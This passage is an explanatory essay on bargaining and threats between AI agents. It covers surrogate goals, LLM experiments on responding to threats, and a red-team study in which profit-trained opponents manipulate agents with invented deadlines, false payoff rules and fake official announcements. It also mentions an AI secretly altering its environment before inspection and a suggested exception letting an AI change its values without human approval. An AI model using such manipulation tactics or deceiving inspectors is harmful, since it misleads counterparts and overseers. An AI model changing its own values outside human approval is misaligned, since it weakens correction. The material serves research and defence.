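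One side can sometimes do something similar alone by adopting a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob can make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

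In the Row and Column game, Row's agent could adopt a surrogate goal and treat a threat to burn 2 as seriously as the threat to pay Row 2 for playing T. The outsider would still gain 3 if Row pays and lose 2 if Row refuses. But after a refusal, Row and Column would play B and R, and Row would get 10 instead of 6. If Row pays 30% of the time, it would then average 9.1 instead of 6.3. Column would be worse off, getting 10 after a refusal instead of 14. If Row always pays, it still gets only 7, because the surrogate goal reduces Row's loss from refusing but doesn't discourage the outsider from making the offer.

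This works only if Row accepts as often as before, even though refusing is now harmless. If Row started refusing more often, the outsider would go back to the original threat. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a similar problem in bargaining between AI systems. An agent that expects disagreement to be harmless might demand more from the start, and its counterpart could then refuse to take part. The agents might also disagree about which safe improvement to use.

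DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both can commit and discover too late that their demands conflict. A promise to back down in that case might not help, because the other system could exploit it by demanding more. A safe improvement could let both keep their demands but settle the conflict by simulating a war instead of fighting one. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use such arrangements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. The existing proof that each system would want to join under certain conditions assumes that they commit independently and that each can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances.

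### Can language models adopt a surrogate goal?

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested surrogate goals for LLM-based agents in 101 scenarios. Each scenario came with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. The aim was for a model to give in to the threat to burn money as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

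Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, worked best. A procedure with three separate prompts worked nearly as well. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation. Because the last prompt didn't mention the surrogate goal, the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that burning money was harmless.

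The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned models. The experiment tested older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation. It measured only how the target responded, so it doesn't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten it instead.

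### Will anyone believe the policy?

A policy of refusing deters an outsider only if the outsider knows about it before making the offer or threat. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers several ways AI systems might verify each other's intentions. They could inspect each other's code, but modern neural networks are hard to interpret, and a system could secretly change something in its environment before an inspection. A much more capable arbitrator could assess both sides, but running it might take more resources than it saves. Systems that already trust each other could vouch for third parties, but vouching can't establish that initial trust.

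Past behaviour is weaker evidence for a mixed policy than for a simple one. If Row has refused 7 of 10 offers, it might be following the 30% rule, or it might accept half of all offers and have refused more often by chance. Under the second policy, making another offer is profitable. An outsider who sees Row refuse every time can be more confident about its policy, but Row has to lose money repeatedly to build that record.

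### Which offers should it refuse?

An agent that turned down every conditional payment would be hard to manipulate, but it would also miss useful contracts, such as the neighbour's payment to the factory for using the clean process. A better test is whether the offer would leave the agent worse off than if nobody had made it. Row gets less than its original 10 whether it pays the outsider or refuses, whereas the factory earns more with the payment.

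To apply this test, an agent must predict how everyone else will react. Column's bribe for playing T, for example, looks like a simple reward but leaves Row worse off. The test also covers only the agent's own interests, so a polluter could use it to justify resisting a tax that benefits everyone else.

In preliminary experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, even strong language models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, until the researchers added instructions against it. A threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, for example, is pointless.

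In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses by training opponents to make money. They repeatedly varied an opponent's instructions, played each version against a fixed language-model agent and kept the most profitable ones. They did this in an ultimatum game, an auction, a trade negotiation and a public-goods game. The trained opponents earned more against every model tested, and they often got agents to accept deals that were worse than walking away.

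Most of their tactics were messages that looked like ordinary negotiation but contained invented deadlines, false descriptions of how the game calculated payoffs, or fake official announcements of new rules. An agent that understood the game perfectly could still calculate the wrong answer if it believed these messages.

Wang and colleagues hardened the agents by having each model summarise its worst failures as a short list of rules, which were then added to its prompt. Against the same opponents, average earnings became positive in the three games where agents had often done worse than walking away, and the most extreme losses in the auction disappeared. Preliminary tests with newly trained opponents were mostly encouraging, but some agents needed further rounds of hardening. The opponents in these games exploited poor decisions, so the results don't show whether an agent could deter a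 binding offer when its best response is to pay.

### Will further training undo it?

Suppose Row starts by paying 30% of the time, offers keep coming, and Column already plays R after a payment and L after a refusal. Row earns 7 each time it pays and 6 each time it refuses, so a learner will pay increasingly often. Under the replicator equation, the probability that Row pays passes 40% after about 0.44 units of time. The outsider then stops losing money and starts to profit.

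A policy that deters offers has the opposite problem, because Row's response is then at an unreached node, where it can drift. Training for other tasks could push it past 40%, and no one would notice until an outsider tried again. Developers could check for this with simulated offers. But if they also trained Row on its earnings in those simulations, they would teach it to pay, because those earnings leave out the benefit of deterring offers by refusing.

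Fixing a response permanently would avoid both problems but could rule out better options later. DiGiovanni's example is developers forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule seems sensible, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis where it couldn't reach anyone. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case.
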